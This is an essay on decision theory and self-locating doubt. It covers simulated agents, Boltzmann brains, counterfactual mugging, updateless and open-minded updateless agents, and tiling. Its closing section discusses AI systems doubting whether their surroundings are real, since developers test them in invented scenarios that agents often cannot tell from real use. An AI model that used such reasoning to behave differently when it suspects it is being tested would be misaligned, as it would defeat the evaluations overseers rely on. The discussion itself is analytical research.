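An agent that doubts it is real may find that its evidence doesn't support any conclusion about the real world, even if it trusts its arithmetic. Someone who imagines a scene can put anything in it, whatever the facts are. If the agent may be in an imagined scene, a footprint or a thermometer reading may be there only because somebody supposed it. No observation would then favour one view of the real world over another. Fallenstein described an extreme version of this problem, in which people who wouldn't count even their own experience as evidence had to conclude that they were almost certainly l-zombies.

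### A notice by the door

Suppose you are in the warehouse and wonder whether the company prosecutes thieves. Your prior for the hypothesis that it does, H, is 0.5. You see a "Thieves will be prosecuted" notice by the door. Companies that prosecute post this notice in 90% of their warehouses, and companies that don't prosecute post it in 10% of theirs as a bluff. If you are certain that you are real, the notice should raise your credence in H to 0.9.

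But you may be the guard the interviewer is imagining, and she tosses a coin to decide whether to imagine a notice, without considering what the company does. Let *r* be your credence that you are real. The probability that you see a notice is then

0.9*r* + 0.5(1 − *r*) = 0.5 + 0.4*r* if H is true, and

0.1*r* + 0.5(1 − *r*) = 0.5 − 0.4*r* if H is false.

These add up to 1 and you started with even odds, so your credence in H after seeing the notice is 0.5 + 0.4*r*.

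| Your credence that you are real | Your credence in H after seeing the notice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.504 |

An even chance of being imaginary halves what you learn, which is a nuisance but not a disaster. Someone who is almost sure of being imaginary learns almost nothing. (They can still follow a policy that varies with what they see.)

The doubt weakens the evidence mainly because the interviewer tosses a coin to decide what an imagined guard sees. Suppose instead that she knows the company well and imagines each warehouse as it really is. An imagined guard then sees a notice 90% of the time if H is true and 10% if it is false, just as a real guard does, and *r* drops out of the calculation. You should be 90% confident that the company prosecutes thieves even if you are sure that you are imaginary. If she copies the real wall with probability *a* and tosses the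 coin otherwise, your credence in H should be 0.5 + 0.4(*r* + *a*(1 − *r*)). If *a* is 0.75, that credence is 0.80 even when *r* is only 0.01.

Predictors often have a reason to be accurate. An interviewer who wants to know how an applicant would behave as a guard in this warehouse has to imagine accurately whatever might affect his choice, except what she is deliberately supposing. So the imagined guard can learn a lot about the real world, though only as far as the interviewer understands it. He can't learn whether the cameras are really off or whether he really got the job, because she made those things up, and they may be what he most needs to know.

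Evidence in a hypothetical can even be misleading. If the interviewer always imagines the wall of a company of the opposite kind, the notice is evidence against H whenever *r* is below 0.5, and at an *r* of 0.01 your credence in H falls to 0.108. Similarly, in counterfactual mugging, Omega imagines telling you "tails" only if the coin landed heads.

The calculation also assumes that notices are equally common in real and imagined warehouses, so that seeing one doesn't affect *r*. If the interviewer imagined a notice only one time in twenty, seeing one would raise *r* from 0.5 to 0.91 and your credence in H to 0.86. If she always imagined one, *r* would fall to 0.33 and your credence in H to 0.63.

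Looking for more evidence helps if the interviewer imagines things carelessly, but not if she imagines a consistent scene without caring whether it is true. Suppose you start with an *r* of 0.01 and find ten separate signs, each as informative as the notice, which all suggest that the company prosecutes thieves. If the interviewer tosses a new coin for every sign, all ten would rarely agree in her imagination, so their agreement raises *r* to 0.64 and your credence in H to 0.82. But if she tosses one coin and makes all ten signs agree with it, your credence in H ends up at 0.502.

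### How did you hear about the predictor?

The objection is harder to answer when the evidence concerns predictors themselves. You believe in Newcomb's predictor because of things you have read, heard or watched. Neal stipulates that participants have such strong evidence about the setup and the predictor's accuracy that they ignore the possibility of being mistaken. But if you are the simulation, the predictor supplied that evidence, so taking the doubt more seriously seems to weaken your reason for it.

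The formula for the notice doesn't apply here. It assumed that your chance of being real was the same whether or not H was true, but if there is no predictor, nobody is simulating you to predict you. Suppose you start with a probability of 0.1 that there is a predictor who simulates people like you, and that if there is one, you are equally likely to be real or its simulation. You then come across an impressive record of its successes. A real person would see such a record 90% of the time if the predictor exists and 10% of the time if it doesn't. A simulated person would see one half the time, because the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to show it.

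After seeing the record, your credence that the predictor exists should rise from 0.1 to about 0.44, and your credence that you are its simulation from 0.05 to about 0.16. So a record that the predictor may have made up can still support the idea that it did. This makes sense because a predictor must exist to make up your evidence about predictors.

The doubt undermines your evidence for the details of your situation. A simulated participant who reads about a million dollars and an opaque box has no guarantee that either exists, or that anyone will act on their choice in the way the rules describe. The argument for one-boxing depends on those details being true, as well as on there being a simulator.

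### Brains that form by chance

Philosophers and physicists have argued about a similar puzzle in cosmology. In 1998, astronomers found strong evidence that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. On the simplest explanation, the universe will expand forever and never quite cool to absolute zero. Random fluctuations of matter might then continue for so long that Boltzmann brains, the short-lived brains with false memories, vastly outnumber ordinary ones. Most brains that ever have exactly your present experiences would then be Boltzmann brains.

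In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2017) rejects the obvious reply that we can see we aren't Boltzmann brains. He imagines a conversation in which one scientist proposes looking at the radiation left over from the Big Bang, waiting a moment and looking again, since a random fluctuation would have vanished by then. The other answers that most observers who remember looking twice would also be random fluctuations.

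But a Boltzmann brain's knowledge of physics would have formed by chance too, including whatever made it believe in Boltzmann brains. If you conclude that you are probably one, you lose your reasons for thinking so. Following the philosopher David Albert, Carroll calls a theory like this cognitively unstable. He accepts that such a theory could be true and that we couldn't gather evidence against it, because that evidence would probably be random too. He recommends giving such theories a prior probability of zero or very close to it. The rule applies to theories of the universe, so you can't keep the theory and assume that you are one of the lucky observers.

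An agent could adopt the same rule for predictors and refuse from the outset to consider any world that contains many simulated people with false beliefs, but there are good reasons not to. In *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*, Maggiani repeats an objection by the philosopher Matthew Kotzen about a group that manipulates all your evidence, including your evidence about the group. You could never have evidence-based reasons to believe in this conspiracy, but that alone doesn't make it wildly improbable.

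As with brains in vats, ruling out large numbers of deceived people in advance would let you predict that any technology for creating them will fail or go unused. In an example from *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains* (Elga 2024), humanity builds sensors that will trigger the creation of a huge number of simulated, deceived people if a nuclear war starts. We could then conclude that, unless the machinery mysteriously fails, there will never be a nuclear war, but building it obviously wouldn't keep the peace.

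Carroll's rule may also be unnecessary. In *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, Page (2017) agrees that theories that predict many Boltzmann brains are unstable, but argues that ordinary Bayesian reasoning already rules out such theories.

### A pill that scrambles labels

Elga (2025) argues in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* that the instability is an illusion. In one example, you swallow a pill from a bottle you are fairly sure contains aspirin. Then you look at the label, which seems to describe Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random descriptions on pill bottles. If you haven't taken Labelscramble, you can trust the label, so you have taken it. If you have taken it, you can't trust the label, so you seem to have no reason to think you took it.

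Elga's solution is to ask how likely you were to have this experience under each hypothesis. If you were certain beforehand that only Labelscramble could make you see these words, you should now be certain that you took it. You can reach this conclusion without trusting the label, just as a doctor can diagnose a fever without believing what a delirious patient says.

More realistically, you might think of fifty things that could have gone wrong, such as a different drug, a mix-up at the factory or a problem with your eyes. If they were all equally likely beforehand and equally likely to produce these words, you should be confident that something is wrong, but only about 2% confident that it is Labelscramble. And if you knew that Labelscramble made people see a hundred random characters, a readable label would be almost conclusive evidence that you hadn't taken it. You don't go back and forth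 between trusting and distrusting the label in any of these versions.

The Boltzmann brain case resembles the case of the drug that produces random characters. Most Boltzmann brains, which form by chance, would presumably experience a jumble, whereas your experiences make sense. *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain* (Dogramaci and Schoenfield, 2024) uses this difference to argue that evidence for a universe full of Boltzmann brains isn't evidence that you are one. Suppose the odds that you were a Boltzmann brain started at 1 to 100. To make the odds even, your experiences would have to be 100 times as likely for a Boltzmann brain as for an ordinary person, but they are less likely.

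Even if the data support a universe full of Boltzmann brains, and such a universe makes it more likely that you are one, it doesn't follow that the data make it more likely that you are one. In roulette, learning that the ball landed on 1 or 2 makes it more likely that it landed on 2 or 3, and learning that it landed on 2 or 3 makes it more likely that it landed on 3 or 4. But if it landed on 1 or 2, it can't have landed on 3 or 4. Dogramaci and Schoenfield accept that their view conflicts with the principle of dividing credence equally among people with the same experiences, and they reject that principle.

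This argument is much less reassuring to someone who has just met a predictor. A predictor's simulation of you is meant to have the experiences you would have, so those experiences aren't a random jumble. Simulated people may also be more likely than real people to hear about predictors. In the earlier calculation, half of the simulated people see a record of the predictor's successes, while a real person has about a 14% chance of seeing one, so seeing the record multiplies your odds of being simulated by about 3.5.

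### Can you go back to trusting everything?

Suppose you agree that you can't reasonably be confident of being a Boltzmann brain. Carroll and others hope that you can then trust ordinary science again. In an earlier paper, Dogramaci argued that you could even keep believing that the universe is full of Boltzmann brains. The belief that you are one would rest entirely on ordinary science, so you can't keep it if you reject the science. In 2024, Elga agreed that confidence in being a Boltzmann brain would be unreasonable, but pointed out that this doesn't restore your trust in the science, since you might conclude only that "something fishy" is going on.

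Pittard's *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge* turns this into a new argument for scepticism. Suppose you seem to remember cosmologists agreeing that Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary brains. If they are right, and you divide your credence equally, you are probably a Boltzmann brain. If they never agreed on this, something has badly misled you, perhaps a conspiracy, a realistic dream or a simulation, and you should trust your other beliefs less too. You can keep your ordinary outlook only if you think the cosmologists did agree but were wrong. That gets harder as the evidence gets stronger, and would be very hard if the evidence were as good as our evidence that there is more than one galaxy. Pittard thinks the real evidence is currently much too weak to cause this problem.

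One could object that someone so badly misled should also distrust their reasoning, and therefore Pittard's argument. Pittard replies that many deceptions affect what people see and remember but not how well they reason. This reply is plausible when a predictor is simulating you, because it needs the simulation to reason exactly as you do.

The cosmologists' predicament may have a mundane explanation. Maggiani suggests that our best model of the universe is accurate only over a limited range of times, just as quantum field theory works well except at very short distances. We could then trust the model about the past and present without believing what it implies about the extremely distant future. Mundane explanations also deserve attention in Newcomb's problem, where a long record of correct predictions might be a magic trick.

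Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, is less convinced that anyone can return to their ordinary beliefs. If Boltzmann brains are likely, many of them are making the same reassuring argument and reaching the wrong conclusion. He also thinks that anyone who seriously doubts their surroundings should doubt their memory just as much. They would be left with about half a second of impressions, and couldn't be sure they had carried the 2 in a sum. A simulator might also have given you false memories, including everything you think you know about why people run simulations. Godfrey-Smith isn't worried that he is simulated, because he thinks our ordinary picture of the world gives little reason to expect large numbers of simulated people.

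At the other extreme, *The Boltzmann Brains Puzzle* (Avni 2023) argues that it may be rational to believe that you are probably a Boltzmann brain, and that cosmologists shouldn't change their methods to avoid this conclusion. According to Pittard, Avni assumes that an ordinary person with apparent memories of strong evidence for Boltzmann brains should believe that evidence. Pittard disagrees because such a person may have more reason to suspect that the memories are misleading.

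In *Realism about the external world* (2026), McQueen and Müller, who disagree about whether there is an external world, debate a much more radical theory called Algorithmic Idealism. On this theory, you are fundamentally a pattern with no place in any world, and the probabilities of your next experiences depend only on that pattern, so there is no underlying fact about whether you are the human or the Boltzmann brain. If this is right, you and a perfect simulation of you presumably don't differ in any way that you could be mistaken about. But to choose well in front of the boxes, you would still have to know what follows from your choice.

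### Doubts that use evidence and doubts that don't

The doubt's starting point matters. You may start with a trusted picture of the world, notice that it contains several people who could be you, and realise you don't know which one you are. Or you may start with no such picture and ask which possible worlds contain someone with your experiences, and how likely each was before you had any evidence. Godfrey-Smith makes a similar distinction, and complains that arguments that we live in a simulation often shift from relying on our scientific picture to "who knows?".

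If you doubt that you are real because of what you believe about someone else, you can easily trust too few of those beliefs. Suppose you believe that an interviewer once imagined a guard in this warehouse, and you now notice a chipped green mug on the desk. As far as you know, she has never seen the mug and didn't imagine it. If you're right about that, you aren't the guard she imagined. To keep suspecting that you are, you have to believe that she imagined a guard but reject your belief that she didn't imagine the mug. You may have a reason to do this. For example, she might have imagined an unfamiliar mug to make the scene more convincing. Without such a reason, you are choosing arbitrarily which of your beliefs to doubt.

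This problem disappears if the predictor makes an exact copy of the participant and both read an accurate account of the procedure. Like Lewis's two gods, each has the facts right but does not know which of the two it is. The doubt doesn't undermine the evidence for the predictor, because that evidence is equally reliable for both of them. Dr. Evil is in much the same position, since the Philosophy Defense Force never misleads anyone.

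By contrast, if you suspect that somebody is imagining you but have no evidence that anyone is, your suspicion doesn't rest on evidence that it could undermine, so cognitive instability is no objection to it. But its only support is your prior, which for most people is very low, and it gives you almost no guidance about what to do. The person imagining you might reward honesty, punish it, or have an unrelated purpose, such as trying to remember a dream, so you may as well act as if you were real.

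Doubts about predictors usually combine doubt that relies on evidence with doubt that doesn't. In Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, your doubt relies on evidence because you have a description of a predictor and a reason to think that it simulates people. If you extend the doubt to the description itself, it no longer relies on that evidence. You still suspect that someone may be simulating you, but you have lost your grounds for thinking that the simulation would lead to a payment.

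A person can usually doubt some of their evidence without having to doubt all of it. In a case that Elga adapts from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, a traveller tosses a fair coin to choose between two routes to Shangri-La, and takes route B. Anyone who takes route A has their memory of the journey replaced on arrival with a false memory of taking route B, but still remembers correctly which song they sang on the way. Once the traveller arrives, she would remember route B whichever way she had come, so her credence that she took it should be 0.5, but she can still be certain which song she sang.

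Now suppose she also doubts what she has heard about the city. If she thinks the probability that it replaces memories is *q*, her credence that she took route B should be 1/(1 + *q*). That is 0.5 if she is certain it does, 0.67 if she thinks there is an even chance, and 1 if she is certain it doesn't. Her doubt about the city weakens her doubt about her memory, but she can still settle on a single credence. Similarly, a guard who starts to doubt there was an interviewer has less reason to think she is imagining the dark camera light, and more reason to think the cameras really are off.

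## How can an agent learn while leaving the possibility open?

The guard may never know for certain whether somebody is imagining him, but he can still learn from a dark camera light by acting differently than he would if it were lit. He can follow such a policy even if he never rules out any of the possibilities he started with.

### One term for each observation

Suppose it rains on 30 days in 100 where you live. The forecast says "rain" on 24 of those days, and also on 7 of the 70 dry ones. Carrying an umbrella is a nuisance you would pay $2 to avoid, and getting soaked is as bad as losing $10. Over 100 days, your choices cost you:

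| | After a forecast of "rain" (31 days) | After a forecast of "dry" (69 days) |
|---|---|---|
| You take the umbrella | $62 | $138 |
| You leave it at home | $240 | $60 |

A policy's cost is the sum of one figure from each column. The cheapest policy, at $122, is to take the umbrella after "rain" and leave it after "dry". Always taking it costs $200, and never taking it costs $300.

Updating leads to the same choices. When you hear "rain", your credence in rain goes from 0.3 to 24/31, or about 0.77, so leaving the umbrella at home costs $7.74 on average and taking it costs $2. When you hear "dry", your credence falls to 6/69, or about 0.09, and leaving it at home costs 87 cents on average.

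An updateless agent that hears "rain" still takes into account the 69 days on which the forecast says "dry". But its total loss on those days is the same whatever it does after "rain", so they can't affect its choice.

The same reasoning works for any number of observations. Let π be a policy, π(*o*) the act it assigns to observation *o*, and P(*o*) the prior probability of that observation. Let V(*o*, *a*) be the expected value of doing *a*, given that you have observed *o*. The expected value of the policy is then

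EV(π) = Σ P(*o*) × V(*o*, π(*o*))

with one term for each observation. Each act appears in only one term, so you can choose the acts one at a time. P(*o*) makes its term larger or smaller but doesn't change which act is best. You therefore pick whichever act has the highest V(*o*, *a*), and that is what an agent does when it updates on *o* and maximises expected value.

The sum splits up like this provided that what you get after an observation depends only on what you do after it, and that your policy doesn't change how likely each observation is. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a slightly looser version, in which an updateless agent behaves as if it had updated when its choice has only a negligible effect on other branches and on the branches' probabilities.

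In *Justifying conditionalization*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) prove a similar result about beliefs. They score an agent's credences by how good they are to have in each possible state of the world, and show that, under certain conditions, conditioning on the evidence is the only updating rule with the highest expected score. So an agent that judged everything from its prior, and cared only about the quality of its beliefs, would plan to update.

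### A neighbour who predicts you

Now suppose you have a neighbour who hates umbrellas and predicts you perfectly. Whenever the forecast says "dry", he works out what you would have done if it had said "rain", and gives you $5 if you would have left the umbrella at home.

The term for "dry" now depends on two of your acts, so you can no longer choose them separately. Leaving the umbrella after "rain" costs you an extra $178 over 100 days, but it earns you 69 × $5 = $345 on the other days. The best policy is never to take the umbrella, which leaves you $45 ahead. If the neighbour paid only $2, you would earn $138, which is less than $178, so following the forecast would be better. The two policies break even when he pays about $2.58.

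Suppose he makes his prediction by running a conscious simulation of you hearing "rain". Exactly one of you then hears "rain" each day, the real you on 31 days in 100 and the simulated you on the other 69. When you hear it, your credence in being simulated should be 0.69. Your credence in rain should still be 0.3, so you learn nothing about the weather from the forecast.

You should still act on the forecast if the neighbour pays only $2. Leaving the umbrella would earn 0.69 × $2 = $1.38 on average through the simulation and cost 0.31 × $5.74 = $1.78 on average through the real you. At $5, it would earn $3.45, so you should leave the umbrella, which agrees with the policy calculation. The forecast guides you without changing your credence in rain, because your act after "rain" gets a real person wet only on days when the real forecast is "rain". This is a counterexample to the learning objection's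 assumption that evidence can guide an agent only by changing what it believes about the world.

Demski and colleagues use a variant of counterfactual mugging to show that how you should treat evidence can depend on how the predictor, Omega, treats it. Omega has a biased coin, and every bias is equally likely beforehand. You watch some practice tosses before the toss that counts. If that toss lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega may give you $100, depending on whether you would have paid.

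In one version, Omega considers only what you would have done after the practice tosses you really saw. You should then pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If all ten practice tosses landed heads, that probability is 11/12, so you should refuse. In the other version, Omega considers every set of practice tosses you might have seen, and rewards you with a probability equal to your overall chance of paying. You should then pay even after ten heads, because being willing to do so raises your chance of a reward in cases where you saw different tosses.

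### When nobody acts on the hypothetical

Most people who imagine you do nothing with the result. Let *h* be your credence that you are in an idle daydream of this kind, where things are worth *k* whatever you do. An act *a* is then worth (1 − *h*) × V(*a*) + *h* × *k*, where V(*a*) is its value if you are real. The difference between two acts is

(1 − *h*) × (V(*a*) − V(*b*))

and *k* has dropped out. After a forecast of "rain", and with no neighbour to pay you, taking the umbrella is better by $5.74 if you are certain of being real. If you are 99% sure that you are in a daydream, it is better by about 6 cents, and you still take it.

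The guard who was almost certain of being imaginary learned almost nothing from the notice about thieves. He can still use the notice by asking how likely the company would be to prosecute if he were real and had seen it. That probability is 90%, and if nobody acts on what the imagined guard does, only that probability should affect his choice.

Idle hypotheticals can matter to agents that choose in other ways. Bill gave a doubting evidential reasoner a reason to pay by simulating people without telling Omega. *Coherent Care*, an essay by Demski, finds a similar difference between two standards for a fair decision problem. The first requires the agent's expectations about what it will observe to match what happens, so it makes no difference if Omega imagines something and doesn't act on it. The second is stricter and requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate whenever anyone consults the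 agent, even in imagination. Omega may then imagine only agents who know that they might be imaginary, and one more idle hypothetical can change what the agent has to believe elsewhere.

### Does an updateless agent avoid information?

In 2024 Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on updateless agents, argued that being updateless has a drawback that people often overlook. Soto's main example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If you plan to watch the other driver and swerve only if they don't, and they can predict this, they will drive straight at you and you will swerve. If you had committed to going straight whatever you saw, they might have swerved instead.

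So letting your action depend on what the other driver does can hurt you. Even thinking about the other driver can hurt you, because you might realise that they are going to drive straight. An agent that notices this may hurry to commit to driving straight before it has thought about much else. If both drivers do this, they crash.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent can learn, because it responds to each piece of information in the way its earlier self would have wanted. It has reason to stay ignorant only if somebody would punish it for learning something, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody should be able to profit from doing that. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can let its acts depend on information, and admitted to having caricatured such agents as scared. Soto's remaining concern is that the agent uses its prior to decide which information to respond to, and that prior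 may be wrong. Two agents with different priors may each follow a policy that looks excellent to them and still crash.

These positions are compatible. An updateless agent expects, by its own prior, to do no worse with free information that nobody else reacts to, since it could adopt a policy that ignores the information. Soto asks how well the agent will actually do, which also depends on how good its prior is.

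Some readers hoped that software could avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. Soto answered that this decision would depend on what the software had learned, so a rival could still exploit it. If the decision didn't depend on what it had learned, the software would be updateless. Another reader suggested that an agent should update on its own calculations but not on its observations. Soto doubted that there is a sharp line between the two, or that every other agent would respect it.

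### When an agent has no reason to change itself

Demski and colleagues prove something close to Yudkowsky's claim. They ask when an agent would prefer to alter its own future choices, for instance by making itself unable to respond to something it might learn. They say a property "tiles" if an agent that has it isn't motivated to change it. CDT doesn't tile, because a causal reasoner who expects to face Newcomb's problem would want to become a one-boxer before the predictor makes its prediction.

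Their simplest theorem covers an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once. They assume payoffs depend on what the agent does, not on how it reasons. Any plan that includes self-modification then has the same value as a plan that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because an agent that has already planned everything never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee.

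Demski and colleagues also prove a theorem about an agent that chooses one response at a time and knows only that its later choices will follow the same rule. This theorem needs stronger assumptions. Each self-modification can change only one response, and the agent must expect its separate choices to fit together. The agent must also judge the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They describe their results as sketches.

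*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this last assumption. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by some amount, modifying itself can look better by at most that amount. For a suitable learning agent, the average error shrinks to zero over time. But the main result still assumes that the agent's expectations about one of its responses don't depend on what it does in another. Without that assumption, the agent must either accept a limited kind of optimality or explore its environment to find the best policy.

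A reader of one of Demski's essays doubted that an early decision and a later one are as interchangeable as these theorems require. When people decide how to program an AI, their decision correlates mostly with other people's decisions, whereas a superintelligent AI making the same choice a thousand years later would have more in common with other superintelligent AIs. Demski agreed that this was a big assumption, but expected to need one of this sort to justify updateless decision theory. The reader wouldn't generally want to rely on the assumption in practice.

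The theorems also compare the agent's options using its own prior, so an agent with a foolish prior may be just as content to stay as it is. Demski and colleagues think this is a serious problem for agents that need time to reason, because such an agent's beliefs can be almost arbitrary before it has thought much.

### A driver nobody thought of

Learning is harder when the prior leaves out the truth. According to *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, no Bayesian agent can include every possible truth in its prior, even in theory. The standard proofs that its beliefs will approach the truth apply only if its starting assumptions hold. Agents that update also have this problem, but an updateless agent may keep using the faulty prior to choose all its actions.

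*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023), a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, illustrates this with another game of Chicken. Alice's opponent predicts her policy perfectly and moves first, and she sees his move before making hers. She gets 0 if only he swerves, −1 if only she does and −10 if they crash. If she would swerve on seeing him drive straight, he will drive straight and she will get −1, but if she would drive straight whatever he did, he will swerve and she will get 0. So she commits to driving straight.

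Suppose there are also crazy drivers, who never swerve. If Alice's prior for meeting one is *c*, a policy of always driving straight is worth −10*c*, while swerving when the other driver doesn't is worth −1. She should be willing to swerve if *c* is above 0.1. But Alice has never thought of crazy drivers, so her *c* is zero.

Then she sees a car coming straight at her. If she takes seriously the possibility of being a hypothetical, she may reason that no real opponent would do this to someone with her policy, so she must be in her opponent's forecast, where driving straight will make the real opponent swerve. But if the other driver is real and crazy, she will keep driving straight and crash, confident that she isn't in a real car. An agent with a bad prior can mistake strong evidence that its prior is wrong for proof that it is imaginary.

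Macé and colleagues call an agent closed-minded if it sticks to its plan after thinking of a new possibility. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had known of that possibility, then follows the best policy still available under that prior. Suppose seeing the car makes Alice think of crazy drivers, and she decides she should have given them a prior of 0.5. Driving straight is then worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves. She is still updateless in a sense, because she judges policies from the start of the game and doesn't simply condition on the car she sees.

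Her open-mindedness can be exploited. An ordinary predictor can foresee that seeing an oncoming car will make her think of crazy drivers and swerve, so he drives straight at her. She gets −1, where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that no approach can always be optimal by the revised prior and also safe from this kind of exploitation. They define one version of open-mindedness for each aim, and prefer the one that is optimal by the revised prior but risks exploitation.

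Macé and colleagues don't say how to choose the revised prior. One popular rule is to keep the ratios between the credences you already had. This rule doesn't directly constrain the credence you give to the new possibility, which is what Alice most needs to know. Some philosophers also reject it because thinking of a new possibility can itself be evidence about the old ones. Macé and colleagues also don't promise that an agent will stay open-minded. It may come to prefer a fixed policy, for example because others can simulate a fixed policy more easily.

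### Paying every week for the same toss

A prior can also include the real world but give too much weight to other worlds. According to LessWrong's topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski edited in May 2026, updateless decision theory works well for clearly defined problems with high prior probability, but fails "in some senses" to learn.

In 2024 Demski illustrated this with a repeated counterfactual mugging. Omega tells you that its coin landed tails, and you pay $100. A week later it asks for another $100 because of the same toss, and says it will keep coming every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 in every week in which it predicted you would pay. By your prior, paying is worth $4,950 each week, so an updateless agent never stops. By the hundredth week, the agent has paid $10,000 to benefit a version of itself that it may be quite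 sure doesn't exist.

Several readers were happy to keep paying. One noted that the case is much like a single mugging paid in instalments. Demski accepted that the example convinces only people who already half agree, and preferred a different example.

In that example, your prior gives you an even chance of living on Earth or in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update. You are on Earth, and Omega asks you for $100 in an ordinary counterfactual mugging. If the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950 to you, the best policy by your prior is to refuse. Your payoff in Lizard World depends on what you do on Earth, so you have to consider what the lizards want even after you see that there are none around you. If your prior for Lizard World were one in a thousand, a reward of about $5 million would have the same effect.

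Wei Dai objected that an updating agent can also have a foolish prior. For example, it might spend its life avoiding apples because it believes a god will reward this after death. Demski thinks updateless agents have a worse version of the problem. One difference is that an updating agent can stop caring about Lizard World once it has good evidence that it lives on Earth. Another reader pointed out that for every world that rewards updating, there may be one that punishes it. Demski conceded overstating the problem, but didn't expect such worlds to cancel out exactly.

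To keep such worlds from determining your choices forever, Demski suggested a condition called Eventual Learning. Let P<sub>*t*</sub> be the credences you would have at time *t* if you had updated on everything so far. At each time, you choose the policy that is best according to P<sub>*f*(*t*)</sub>, where *f*(*t*) never decreases and eventually passes every fixed time. You still act on old credences, but you eventually take account of everything you learn.

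For example, suppose that in week *t* you use the credences you had in week *t*/10. You learn in week 1 how the coin landed, but you don't act on that knowledge until week 10, after paying Omega nine times. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, you would keep paying, because the credences you used would always be too old to reflect the latest toss. Eventual Learning therefore lets you cooperate with Omega about recent events while still eventually acting on what you learned about old ones.

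The drawback is that you no longer follow the policy that is best by your original prior. Nine payments are worth $44,550 by that prior, while paying every week for a year is worth $257,400, so before the toss you would want to commit to paying for longer. The condition also doesn't specify how long the delay should be, and with no delay you would be an ordinary updating agent. Demski wasn't sure that the condition is a requirement of rationality.

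Eventual Learning may not even stop you from paying if you doubt that you are real. If Omega runs a conscious simulation of your whole history whenever the coin lands heads, both the real you and the simulated you remember hearing "tails". Conditioning on that memory leaves your credence in tails at 0.5 in week 10 and every week after. Eventual Learning makes you stop paying only if what you have learned includes the toss itself, not just your experience of hearing about it.

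Demski's main argument for sometimes updating is that we don't know exactly which prior we endorse. Suppose designers want an AI to use the human prior and have narrowed it down to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster. They would want the AI to find out which candidate is right and drop the other, not to compromise between them forever. Demski thinks people are in the same position with their own priors. Soto replied that for any piece of information, you still have to choose between using it and keeping the benefits of ignoring it. Demski was content to use some pieces and ignore others.

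### Splitting the difference between hypotheses

Demski also considered treating the possible worlds as if they were parties to a negotiation. Suppose you have $500 and Omega will visit five times about the same toss. You choose how often to pay to maximise the product of what you would end up with on heads and on tails. You therefore pay twice, which leaves you with $300 on tails and $20,500 on heads, a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times gives $200 and $30,500, a product of 6.1 million, and paying every time gives a product of zero because you have nothing left on tails.

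*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) turns this idea into a method for an AI that has to learn what people value. In its example, people value either puppies or rainbows, with even odds, and the AI will soon find out which. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, filling it with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, and a mismatch is worth nothing. On average, always making rainbows is worth 50, always making puppies 45, and making whatever people turn out to value 95. An updateless AI therefore learns what people value and acts on it, as in the umbrella example.

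But people might also care about worlds where human values are different. Someone who loves puppies might want them to exist even in the world where people love rainbows. *Geometric UDT* calls such values "nosy neighbors". If people care about both worlds equally, the AI's act in each world affects the value of the other, and the sum no longer splits into a separate part for each world. Always making rainbows is now worth 100 on average, while making whatever people value is still worth 95, so the AI makes rainbows even after discovering that people love puppies.

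It is hard to rule this out just by declaring that other worlds don't exist. Somebody in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, and people in the puppy world might care about what happens in the simulation. Mathematics may also contain descriptions of both worlds that people could care about.

Under the proposed method, the AI first works out how well it would score under each hypothesis about human values if it simply updated. It then looks for policies that score higher under every hypothesis, and chooses the one with the largest product of gains. It can't make rainbows everywhere, because that would score worse than updating under the puppy hypothesis. The AI still behaves as if it were maximising expected value under some fixed prior, but this may not be its actual prior.

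One reader thought the AI should just make rainbows, which take fewer resources to make. If people care about both worlds equally, there is no point in finding out which one they are in. *Geometric UDT* replies that this would be right if people had an even mixture of both values. If they have only one of the two and don't yet know which, making rainbows everywhere risks a catastrophe the AI could have avoided.

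The method has trouble when two hypotheses about values are exact opposites. Any gain under one is a loss under the other, so the product of gains never rises above zero, and the AI has no reason to make changes that would be improvements under every other hypothesis. A very broad starting range of hypotheses could easily include such pairs.

All these proposals need a prior from somewhere. *Coherent Care* describes this as a real drawback of updateless decision theory, since CDT and EDT can work from an agent's present state of mind alone. One partial remedy it mentions is to make the prior part of that state of mind, alongside the agent's current credences, so that the agent can revise both.

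## What happens when AI systems doubt that their surroundings are real?

An AI system has more reason than the guard in the warehouse to doubt that it is real, because developers routinely run their systems in invented settings. A company might ask a model to break into the computers of a firm that doesn't exist, or to help with a made-up research project, and watch what it does. Such a test is a hypothetical because the company runs it to decide something, such as whether to release the model.

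Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer argue in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) that AI agents can be justified in doubting whether their situation is real. An AI agent receives its surroundings as a stream of bits, which a developer could in principle reproduce exactly. A person might argue that they can't be a simulation because simulated consciousness isn't real consciousness. Kovarik and colleagues don't see how an AI agent could use this argument, since it runs on a computer whether or not its surroundings are real. They add that many simple agents already can't tell the tests they go through from real use. Many of these agents don't reason about the matter, but a programmer could easily write one that does.

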